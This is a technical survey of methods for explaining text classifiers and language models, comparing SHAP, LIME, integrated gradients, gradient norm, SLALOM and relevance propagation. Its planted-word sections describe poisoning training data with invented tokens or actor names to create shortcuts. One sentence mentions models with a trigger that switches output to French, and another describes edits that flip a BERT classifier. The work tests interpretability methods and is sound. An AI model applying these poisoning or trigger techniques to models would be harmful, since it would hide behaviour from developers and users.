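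Suppose "good" has value 2 and importance 1, and "the" has value 0.5 and importance −1. Since e¹ is 2.72 and e⁻¹ is 0.37, "good" gets 88% of the weight and "the" gets 12%. The log-odds of "the good" are then 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 1.82, whereas adding the values would give 2.5. Deleting "the" raises the log-odds to 2, even though its value is positive, because "the" takes weight away from "good". "Good good" has the same log-odds as "good".

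A transformer can represent any SLALOM exactly, because a single attention head can use each token's importance as its attention score and pass on its value. Both numbers can also be recovered from a classifier that works this way. Running it on single tokens gives their values, here 0.5 for "the" and 2 for "good". Running it on "the good" gives 1.82, so the share of "good" is (1.82 − 0.5)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.88, and its importance exceeds that of "the" by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A vocabulary of m tokens needs only 2m − 1 runs.

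This direct calculation is numerically unstable with real classifiers, so the team fits SLALOM to a sample of the classifier's outputs. A fast version uses random pairs of tokens from the text and took 2.0 seconds per text in the timing comparison, about half as long as LIME. A slower version, designed for accuracy, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens missing.

On the ten-word task, SLALOM's mean squared error was 0.07 to 0.28, lower than the additive model's for every transformer. The scores can also help find weaknesses in a real classifier. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, words such as "anyway", "somehow" and "probably" had high importance and strongly negative values. Four small edits to a positive review, such as adding some of these words, made the model classify it as negative, though its content barely changed.

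### Predicting amounts and ranking words

The team tested SLALOM on real film and restaurant reviews by removing up to ten random tokens and using each method's explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the second-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. LIME and SHAP did no better than layer-wise relevance propagation.

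Part of the gain may come from how the team fitted the surrogates, so the result may be weaker evidence than it appears that additive scores don't suit transformers. The team fitted SLALOM to texts with up to five tokens removed, which are similar to the test texts, whereas LIME and SHAP normally also learn from versions with far more words removed. Additive scores can also be accurate for small deletions even if the classifier averages over tokens. For example, if SLALOM gives all 200 tokens in a review equal importance, removing ten together changes the log-odds by only about 5% more than the sum of the ten separate effects. A fairer comparison would include an additive model fitted to the same small deletions as SLALOM.

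On the usual tests of attributions, SHAP did as well as SLALOM. One test inserts tokens into an empty text, highest score first, and measures how quickly the original classification returns. On film reviews, SHAP and the accurate version of SLALOM both averaged 0.032 over the three models, where lower is better. LIME averaged 0.094, mainly because it did badly on GPT-2. Another test deletes the highest-scoring tokens first. SHAP scored 0.868 and SLALOM 0.866, where higher is better. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854 on deletion and SLALOM's better version scored 0.801.

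Insertion and deletion tests use only the order of the tokens, so SLALOM has to combine its two numbers for each token into one. It multiplies the value by e^s, which gives "the" in "the good" a score of +0.18, even though deleting "the" raises the log-odds. Leemann and colleagues derive this product from the correct rate of change, αᵢ(vᵢ − z), where z is the text's log-odds, but they drop z. Dropping it can change the order of the tokens unless z is close to zero. A better ranking formula might therefore put SLALOM ahead in these tests.

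SHAP finds the words that matter most in a text as well as a method designed for transformers does. The results so far therefore don't show that additive explanations are unfit for transformers in general. SHAP's scores are less reliable as measures of how much each word contributes, especially for predicting the effect of changing a large part of the text or for applying a word's score from one text to another. Both uses are safe with a word-count classifier.

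### Two more general limits

Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to many kinds of model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions, but LIME does not.

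The theorem concerns questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. If the model could be any function in a fairly rich class, including ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses complete and linear scores to answer such a question is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

An example with a single feature shows the idea behind the proof. Suppose that two loan models both give a score of 0.6 to an applicant who earns $40,000. Near that income, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls. One can adjust both models far from that income until each one's average score over the baseline is 0.4. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for both models, so the attribution can't distinguish them. The proof extends this construction to any local behaviour and any attribution.

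This result describes the worst case, and the methods could do better on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include text.

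The theorem also assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, so it doesn't directly cover tokens, which are either present or absent. Still, SHAP can fail in a similar way with tokens. In the two-word example, "good" could score 0.2 whatever the effect of deleting it from the full text, as long as the word's effect when "not" is absent makes up the difference.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model on inputs that answer it. They estimate that checking whether a model reacts to a ten-pixel watermark would take about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Some questions about text need far fewer. Testing whether a review would change class without the word "good" takes one extra run, although the shortened text may be odd.

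Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation of one decision reveals anything about the rest of the model. They start with every function the model might be, given what is already known about it, and keep those that match its output on the input in question. From these, they keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this second set is less flexible than the first, and they measure flexibility by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

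For a linear model, a gradient is as informative as possible, because the gradient and one output determine the whole function. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because the function can change direction immediately beyond the point where the gradient is taken. SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth. It is also uninformative for additive models made of one tree of unlimited depth per feature, even though it gives the exact contribution of every feature in these models.

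That last case shows that an explanation can be entirely correct about one decision and still fail the standard, if the model can behave differently everywhere else. The proofs for SHAP assume numerical data in which two inputs almost never share an exact value. Reviews share many words, so the results don't carry over directly to text. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how simple or stable the model is, or state how far from the given input the explanation holds, and this remedy makes sense for text too. They doubt that current explanations of single decisions would satisfy the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act without such information.

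### Scores for groups of tokens

SLALOM can describe how words dilute each other, but it can't describe negation. The denominator in its formula is always positive, so the log-odds are positive exactly when the sum of the products v·e^s is positive. This is the decision rule of a word-count classifier with weights v·e^s. SLALOM therefore can't classify "a good film", "a bad film", "not a good film" and "not a bad film" all correctly, because no choice of word weights can.

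The remedy is to give scores to groups of tokens as well. Let g be 1 if a version keeps "good" and −1 if it leaves the word out, and let n be the same for "not". The small model's log-odds are then exactly

−0.2 + 0.1g − 0.9n − 0.5gn

The last term is the interaction. Without it, the formula is off by 0.5 for each of the four versions, and no additive formula does better if all versions count equally.

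Any classifier's outputs on the versions of a text can be written this way, with one term for every possible group of tokens. But a 100-word text has about 75 million five-word groups alone, and older methods that try all groups up to a certain size only work for about 20 words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) avoids trying every group by assuming that most of the terms are close to zero. It chooses the versions so that the terms fall into a limited number of bins, and calculates the total in each bin from the outputs. If a bin contains only one large term, running the classifier on shifted patterns of deletions changes the total's sign in a way that identifies the tokens involved. The technique comes from error-correcting codes, which recover messages from noisy signals.

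In one example, a review contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Additive methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, which is puzzling for two negative words. SPEX detects the interaction between them. It can handle texts of about 1,000 words and predicts the outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than additive scores do, but it can fail when the outputs depend on many interactions at once.

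SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs for a text of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by using a second regularity. When a group of words has a large interaction, the smaller groups inside it usually have one too. ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of decision trees, which are good at learning such nested patterns, to the outputs for masked texts and then reads the interactions off the trees. In a test on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier with film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 terms described the classifier's outputs nearly as well as the full set of terms from the trees. That is few compared with the number of possible groups, but still a lot for a person to read about one review.

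Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP predicts masked outputs less accurately than a rule that always predicts the average output. An additive model fitted directly to the masked texts did much better. SHAP does worse partly because its scores must match the outputs for the full text and the empty text exactly, while a randomly masked text keeps about half its words. In the two-word example, the best additive scores account for 77% of the variation in the log-odds, and SHAP's account for 53%. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence against treating SHAP scores as amounts than against additive scores in general.

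*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) names SPEX and ProxySPEX among the methods that make interactions practical to compute for large models, but computing interactions exactly still takes exponential time in the worst case.

Interactions can also be interpreted in more than one way. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem. The trolley was heading away from the five people on the track, so there was no reason to pull the lever, but the model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores, while SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The team suggests that the model recognised the familiar puzzle and answered that one instead. One could test this by describing the same situation with a train and a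 switch and seeing whether the error disappears.

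## Planted words as a test of gradient-based explanations

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain how BERT classified a sentence from a film review. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a score in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

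Different scores can all be correct, as they were for "good" in the small model, because the methods measure different things. But the developer wants to know whether the name helped to decide the label. With ordinary words, nobody knows the right answer to check the methods against. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted invented words in the training data, so that they knew in advance which tokens the classifier relied on.

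### Three uses of one gradient

One of the four methods was LIME, and the other three start from the gradient ∇ᵢf, which measures how fast the classifier's output f changes with each number in xᵢ, the input embedding of token i. In BERT-base the embedding has 768 numbers, so the gradient does too. The three methods differ in how they turn those 768 numbers into one score for the token.

The gradient norm, ‖∇ᵢf‖, is the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the embedding, whatever the direction. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against a class. This method ranked "eastwood" first.

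Gradient times input is the dot product ∇ᵢf · xᵢ. It has a sign, and in a linear classifier it equals a feature's weight times its value, which is the feature's exact contribution. It can be zero for a token whose gradient norm is not. Suppose the embedding is (4, −3) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4). The gradient norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, but gradient times input is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The output is locally sensitive to the embedding's direction but not to its length.

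Both methods use the gradient only at the actual text, so they miss a token whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an embedding is a single number x, and the output equals x up to 1 and then stays at 1. For a token with x = 4, the gradient is zero and both methods give a score of zero, although the output would fall to 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradients along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual text:

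IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∇ᵢf at the points b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first quarter of the path and 0 along the rest, so its average is 0.25. The score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the rise in the output between 0 and 4. In a longer text, all the embeddings move along the path together, and the scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline.

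The baseline should represent missing information, but no embedding obviously does. In the example, a baseline of 2 would give a score of 0 instead of 1. Researchers commonly use a vector of zeros or the embedding of a special token, such as the mask token that hides words during BERT's pretraining or the padding token that fills out short texts.

### Planting the answer

The test has five steps.

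1. Choose a kind of shortcut and invent tokens for it that don't occur in the dataset, such as "#0" and "#1".
2. Copy random texts from the dataset, insert the tokens at random positions, and set each label to the one the shortcut dictates, whatever it was before. Bastings and colleagues added enough of these texts to make each dataset 20% larger.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
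4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Run each explanation method on the classifier trained on the mixed data, and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step shows that the classifier relies on the planted tokens. BERT classifiers trained on mixed data got at least 99.7% of the planted texts right in every setting, while those trained on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in these texts predicts the label, so the classifiers trained on mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Planting lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard test would not have revealed this reliance.

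The team used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token gives the label, with "#0" for class 0 and "#1" for class 1. In the token-in-context shortcut, these tokens indicate the class only if another invented token is also in the text. In the ordered pair, both "#0" and "#1" occur, and whichever comes first gives the label. For the two-token shortcuts, the team also scattered single planted tokens over ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token predicted the label on its own.

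Real shortcuts can depend on combinations of words too. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier research in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Neither the token "3" alone nor the same words in another order indicates the review's sentiment.

Each shortcut was planted in three datasets, giving nine settings. SST2 contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long. IMDb contains whole reviews, about ten times as long. The third dataset contains Wikipedia comments. Annotators had labelled 9% of them toxic, often because of a single phrase.

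### Opposite rankings for two networks

Precision is the share of the highest-ranked tokens that were planted, counting only the top token, or the top two for the two-token shortcuts. The team tested BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table gives the average precision over the nine settings, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) |
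| LIME, 3,000 versions of each text | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) as baseline | 0.66 (0.47–0.99) | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.88 (0.67–1.00) |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.36 (0.14–0.79) | 0.82 (0.67–1.00) |

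On BERT, the gradient norm scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine settings. Its lowest score, 0.87, was for the token-in-context shortcut in the long IMDb reviews, where the other methods did far worse. To find both planted tokens in such a review, a person reading down the ranking would need to check about 2 tokens with the gradient norm, 97 with LIME and 214 with gradient times input.

The gradient norm came last on the LSTM. Its precision with the two-token shortcuts was close to 0.5, the score a method gets by finding only one of the two tokens. Gradient times input found every planted token in the LSTM but did poorly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because each layer adds its output to its input, but they did not test this.

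On BERT, integrated gradients with 1,000 steps from a zero baseline had the same precision in all nine settings as gradient times input, which uses a single gradient. This may be because BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its first layer. Shrinking an embedding towards zero then changes almost nothing, as in the example with the embedding (4, −3), and both methods measure the effect of this shrinking. A path from the mask token also changes the vector's direction, which may be why that baseline did better.

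On BERT, LIME found single tokens with a precision of 0.98 or more, but scored only 0.59 to 0.88 on the two-token shortcuts. Its surrogate model gives each token a separate weight, and in these shortcuts neither token has an effect without the other.

Details that a user might leave at the software's default settings mattered about as much as the choice of method:

- Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, so that positive and negative ones cancel, lowered the precision from between 0.87 and 1.00 to between 0.34 and 0.46.
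- Explaining the probability instead of the log-odds lowered the precision of integrated gradients with the mask baseline from 0.70 to 0.28 for single tokens in Wikipedia comments.
- LIME scored 0.88 on the token-in-context shortcut in SST2 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but 0.62 when it used the mask token. The team suspects that this is because BERT doesn't see the mask token during fine-tuning.

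Such differences affect real attempts to find shortcuts. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language classifiers rely less on shortcuts, uses integrated gradients from a zero baseline to pick out suspect words, although it converts the result into scores with a different formula. The German translation study also used integrated gradients on BERT to find place names and other topic cues. These cues look genuine, but the planted-word results suggest that the study could have missed others.

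### What the test leaves open

Bastings and colleagues used English texts, two-class tasks and one training run per setting. The planted tokens had no meaning before training and completely determined the label. A real name such as "eastwood" already has a meaning for BERT and may shift the probability only a little. Because the planted tokens might matter less when the rest of the text supports the same label, the team repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label. The results were very similar.

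The test also checks only which tokens rank highest, which suits the gradient norm. A developer who finds "eastwood" at the top still can't tell whether the name made the review look positive or negative, or by how much. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, can also test amounts, because they set the parameters of small neural networks by hand and so know the correct scores. But those networks take tables of numbers as input, and for text *XAI-Units* also uses planted triggers.

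When a particular cue is already suspected, editing the text is a more direct test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to remove the cue while preserving the meaning, then measures how the classifier's prediction changes. Of ten cues tested this way, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

Erasure tests, which are more common, produce almost the opposite ranking. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) replaced the tokens of a text with the unknown-word token, highest score first, until the predicted class changed. For BERT on SST2, this required replacing 22% of the tokens when SHAP supplied the scores, 38% with integrated gradients, 50% with the gradient norm and 61% in random order.

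Both rankings can be right, because the two tests measure different things. SHAP calculates its scores from texts with words missing, so an erasure test measures nearly the same thing as SHAP. The gradient norm ranks words that support the other class as highly as words that support the predicted one, and removing words that support the other class strengthens the prediction. This hardly matters in the planted texts, because a few tokens determine the class.

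### Same accuracy, different explanations

The 2021 study mainly tested whether explanations stay the same after a change that should make no difference. The team added new layers to a pretrained encoder and trained the resulting classifier. They then trained a second one in the same way on the same data, changing only the random numbers that the new layers started from. The two classifiers gave the same answer for the vast majority of texts. For those texts, the team compared the top quarter of the tokens in each explanation. They measured overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

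As a control, the experiment also compared the first classifier with a copy whose top layers were reset to random values. The figures are averages over four encoders and four datasets.

| Method | Overlap between two trained classifiers | Overlap between a trained classifier and its reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

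An overlap of 68% means about a fifth of the tokens in each list are missing from the other. If a bank used such a classifier, two customers with the same text and the same decision could receive different reasons because of a random number chosen before training.

The explanations may still be right even though they differ. A review often praises a film in several ways, and one classifier may rely on "superb" where another relies on "moving", so faithful explanations of the two should differ. The study presents its test as a check on a principle from the original work on integrated gradients, that models computing the same function should get the same attributions. But two classifiers that agree on most test texts may not compute the same function.

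The right-hand column casts more doubt on the gradient norm. The gradient norm's ranking changed no more when the team reset the top layers than when they retrained them, so it seems to depend mostly on the encoder and very little on what those layers do. SHAP's ranking changed much more. However, the reset copy kept the trained classifier's encoder, so some overlap is expected.

In an erasure test, every method also did better than a random order on the reset copy. A classifier with random top layers still depends on some tokens more than others, and a faithful method should find them, so this result is not the failure the study takes it to be. It does show that a good erasure score is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything sensible.

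Classifiers of different designs agree even less. In *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (2019), Lai, Cai and Tan trained five classifiers to tell positive Yelp reviews from negative ones: two linear word-count classifiers, an ensemble of decision trees called XGBoost, an LSTM with attention, and BERT. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 88.8% to 95.5%. For each review, they listed each classifier's ten most important words according to its built-in measure, such as the weights of a linear classifier. On average, the lists of the two linear classifiers shared eight or nine words, those of a linear classifier and XGBoost shared five or six, and those of a linear classifier and BERT shared about three.

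Part of this gap arises because Lai and colleagues measured BERT's reliance on each word by the last layer's attention from the start marker, which is a poor guide to what BERT uses. For one review of a burrito restaurant, BERT's list included "ingredients" and "quick" but also "me", "i" and a full stop. When the team replaced the built-in measures with LIME or SHAP, the lists of different classifiers became more alike. The classifiers may rely on similar words, or LIME and SHAP may make them look more similar than they are, since both describe every classifier with one score per word. Two classifiers' lists didn't consistently agree more on reviews where the classifiers gave the same answer, and they agreed less on long reviews.

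### Later models

The gradient norm's lead on BERT has not carried over reliably to newer models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. A correct explanation should highlight the verb's subject. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, counting only sentences where the model chose correctly. AttnLRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that Leemann and colleagues compared with SLALOM.

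| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient times input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

On BERT, as in the planted-word test, the gradient norm did well and gradient times input did poorly. On Llama 3.2, the gradient norm was barely better than random scores, and a version of Llama three times as large gave similar results. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why the results differ so much between model families. Grammar is also a less certain guide to which word a model used than a planted word is, since a model could infer that the subject is plural from "these" or "many" instead of the noun. That can't explain the gradient norm's poor result on Llama, though, because AttnLRP found the subject in the same sentences.

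They left out integrated gradients, partly because its results depend on settings such as the baseline, and someone who doesn't know the right answer can't choose those settings. This objection applies whenever the method is used outside a test.

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, found a different ranking on six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. They gave each model a list of examples that fit two rules, plus one that fits only the correct rule. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the letters, but turning "vvv" into "vvvvv" can only mean adding two. A good explanation of the model's next answer should point to that decisive example.

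The gradient norm usually found the planted word more often than gradient times input did, and integrated gradients came last of the three on all six tasks. But no method was reliable across tasks and models, and the gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. In tests on one Gemma model, integrated gradients worked better with a zero baseline than with the padding token as the baseline.

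Removing the examples one at a time was the most accurate method overall, but it did not always identify the decisive example. The models tended to apply certain rules by default. On one task, Gemma 2 2B got 98% of the answers right without the decisive example when its default rule was the correct one. In those cases, removing the example barely changes the output, so the method gives it a low score.

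Researchers still disagree about how well integrated gradients works on large language models. In an example from *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the method gave so much weight to early tokens that it hid the decisive word, "Columbia". The paper attributes this to the path, because embeddings halfway to zero are unlike any text the model has seen in training. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods for choosing influential tokens, but it used those tokens to steer a model's output, and the right ones weren't known in advance. The plain gradient can also be useful on large models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which looked for the tokens behind language models' mistakes, it led to a fix in 96.7% of cases, compared with 100% for two kinds of relevance propagation.

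In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more realistic planted shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones, 0.3% of the training reviews in all. This was enough to lower accuracy on positive reviews from 84% with the original names to 54% with the name planted in negative training reviews. With these names, unlike with "#0", the rest of the review also influences the prediction.

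LIME and the team's own method, Head-based Token Attribution, both separated the planted name from random names better than integrated gradients did. Head-based Token Attribution uses the few attention heads that push the output directly towards one label. It runs the model once per text, while LIME ran it 3,000 times. When the team switched off those heads, the average loss of accuracy caused by the planted names fell from 30 points to 6. The team did not test the gradient norm.

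Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their method scores positions in the text, so it could highlight a full stop where the model has collected information from the whole sentence. Gradient scores are also worth checking by changing the network, as they did with the heads. In language models with a planted trigger that switches the output to French, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that features in the last layers can have high gradient scores even when changing them does not control whether the output switches.

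## Tracing predictions back through large decoder models

Decoder models such as Llama 3.2 generate text from left to right, but they can classify a review if the prompt asks for "Positive" or "Negative" as the next word. AttnLRP traces such an answer back through the network's operations. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for image classifiers. On Llama 3.2, AttnLRP identified the subject of a verb far more reliably than gradient-based scores did.

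### Dividing up the output

Relevance propagation treats the output as an amount to divide. Each unit hands its share, called its relevance, back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j in the next layer, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. For each unit j, the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer, which is called the conservation rule.

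Suppose two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, feed two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) = 3 and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1. The output is 2h₁ − h₂ = 5.

1. The output consists of 6 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so these are their relevances.
2. h₁ received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so its 6 splits into 4 and 2.
3. h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a total of 1. Its −1 therefore splits into −2 for x₁ and +1 for x₂.
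4. In total, x₁ gets 4 − 2 = 2 and x₂ gets 2 + 1 = 3, which add up to the output of 5.

Gradient times input gives the same two scores here, and the two methods agree in any network built only from steps like these. A transformer also contains normalisation and attention, which need other rules, so the two methods give different scores for it.

The simplest form of normalisation divides a vector by its length. The vector (4, −3) has length 5 and becomes (0.8, −0.6). Suppose the output is twice the first normalised entry plus the second, which equals 1. Gradient times input gives the two entries 0.96 and −0.96, which cancel out because making the vector longer doesn't change the output. AttnLRP treats the divisor 5 as a constant, so the entries get 1.6 and −0.6, which add up to the output of 1. This may be a large part of why AttnLRP did so much better than gradient times input on the verbs.

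Attention multiplies a weight by a value vector, and both depend on the text. AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The value vector's half returns to the token that supplied it. AttnLRP uses a linear approximation to pass the other half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. But softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. The approximation loses the relevance for that part, so total relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

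### Forward from the words, backward from the answer

Contextual decomposition runs in the other direction, starting from tokens the user picks, such as "not" and "good". It splits every vector in the network into a part β that comes from those tokens and a part γ that comes from everything else. A matrix can process the two parts separately, but they affect each other at a unit that sets negative numbers to zero. If β = 3 and γ = −2, the unit outputs 1. β alone would produce 3, and adding β to γ raises the output from 0 to 1, so β is credited with the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. The same calculation gives γ a credit of −1. These credits are the Shapley values of the two parts.

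*Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to attention. The extended method can score "not good" as a phrase, which methods with one score per token can't do. It applies the same attention weights to both parts and doesn't divide the weights themselves, so if "not" matters because it changes how much attention "good" receives, its score leaves out that effect. Hsu and colleagues report that this simpler version still reliably picked out words and phrases of opposite sentiment in a BERT classifier. They also report that people trusted its explanations more than those of LIME and SHAP, although trust measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

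A forward method needs a separate calculation for every token or phrase. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working backward from the prediction, so one forward and one backward pass cover all the tokens. A decoder model scores a possible next word by the dot product of its last vector with a fixed vector t for that word. If the last layer were just a matrix A applied to an input x, the score would be t·(Ax), which equals (Aᵀt)·x, so Aᵀt could replace t one layer earlier. Repeating this down to the first layer gives one vector at each position, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the token's input embedding.

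Real layers aren't linear, so the method holds some quantities constant. In Llama's feed-forward step, one number, the gate, multiplies another, the content. If the gate is 0.5 and the content is 4, the product is 2. Holding either number constant credits the other with the whole product, so each gets half. In attention, the value vectors get half the credit, and the queries and keys get a quarter each. With these default shares and a softmax approximation borrowed from AttnLRP, the method looks very close to AttnLRP.

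It also loses relevance in the same way. On 200 factual sentences, the softmax approximation lost about 2.3% of the relevance per layer, and the token scores at the input differed from the model's score by about 73% on average. The token scores may still rank the tokens correctly, but they don't reliably measure how much each token contributed.

### Deletion and insertion

When nobody knows which words a model used, researchers usually judge an attribution by an erasure test. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first, and if the attribution is good, the model's probability for its original answer should fall quickly. An insertion test adds those tokens back to a blank text, and the probability should rise quickly. Researchers usually summarize each test by the area under its probability curve.

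The two tests measure different things. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "moving", either word alone may be enough for the label. An attribution that highlights only "superb" does well on insertion, but the deletion curve stays high until "moving" is also removed.

Jantsch and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the embeddings of removed tokens with zeros. They used 1,000 short film reviews from IMDb, questions about passages from the SQuAD dataset, and factual sentences to complete from the Known 1000 dataset. The table shows the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better.

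| Method | IMDb | SQuAD | Known 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise target propagation | 30.2 | 74.8 | 28.1 |
| Attention, last layer | 11.9 | 60.1 | 19.6 |
| Attention, average of all layers | 11.5 | 72.4 | 19.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.1 | 61.6 | 14.6 |
| Attention rollout | 7.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 1.7 | 29.2 | 8.7 |
| Random scores | 1.5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| Plain gradient | 0.1 | −3.3 | 10.8 |
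| Information flow routes | −0.5 | 12.4 | −4.3 |
| DePass | −15.8 | 59.2 | 16.3 |

Information flow routes estimates how much each position adds to the vectors at other positions, and DePass is a forward decomposition. Target propagation scored highest on all three datasets, but on SQuAD it only narrowly beat a plain average of the attention weights. On deletion alone, attention was slightly ahead on both SQuAD and the factual sentences. Answers in those two datasets usually depend on a few words in one place, which attention seems good at finding. On IMDb, where the evidence is spread over the review, target propagation was far ahead. Target propagation took 129 seconds on SQuAD, compared with about an hour and a half for DePass.

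The results support this way of tracing predictions. But they don't show that target propagation improves on AttnLRP, the most similar method, because the comparison didn't include any version of relevance propagation.

Like other erasure tests, this one also uses inputs unlike the training data, because the texts have missing tokens and no real token has an embedding of zeros. A ranking can therefore score well on deletion by picking the tokens whose absence is most disruptive, regardless of what they convey about the film.

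### Adding second derivatives

The backward methods approximate each step of the network by a straight line, so they can miss effects. If the output is x² and x is 0, the gradient is 0 and x looks irrelevant, although changing x in either direction changes the output. The second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is 2.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, build this into a score for decoder models:

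score = M · (½S + ½I)

M is the share of attention that flows from the token to the answer's position, calculated by a form of rollout that also uses the lengths of the value vectors. S is the size of the second derivatives for the token's embedding. I is how much masking the token changes the model's probabilities for the next word. None of the three can be negative, so the score doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the answer.

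The paper's case for S is weaker than it appears. Its main example of a failing gradient is a unit that outputs zero because its input is negative, but the second derivative is also zero there. The paper also argues that second derivatives capture interactions between tokens. The full table of second derivatives does, but the formula HETA uses to estimate S keeps only the entries for the token's own embedding, so it would miss an interaction between "not" and "good".

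The second derivatives helped in the experiments. One test measured how well the top-ranked tokens matched the words that two language models had marked as supporting an answer. Averaged over four decoder models, F1 was 0.81 for the full method, 0.72 without S, 0.69 without I and 0.64 without M, so S contributed the least of the three. On an ordinary deletion test with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), HETA scored 0.60, the next best method 0.59 and integrated gradients 0.52.

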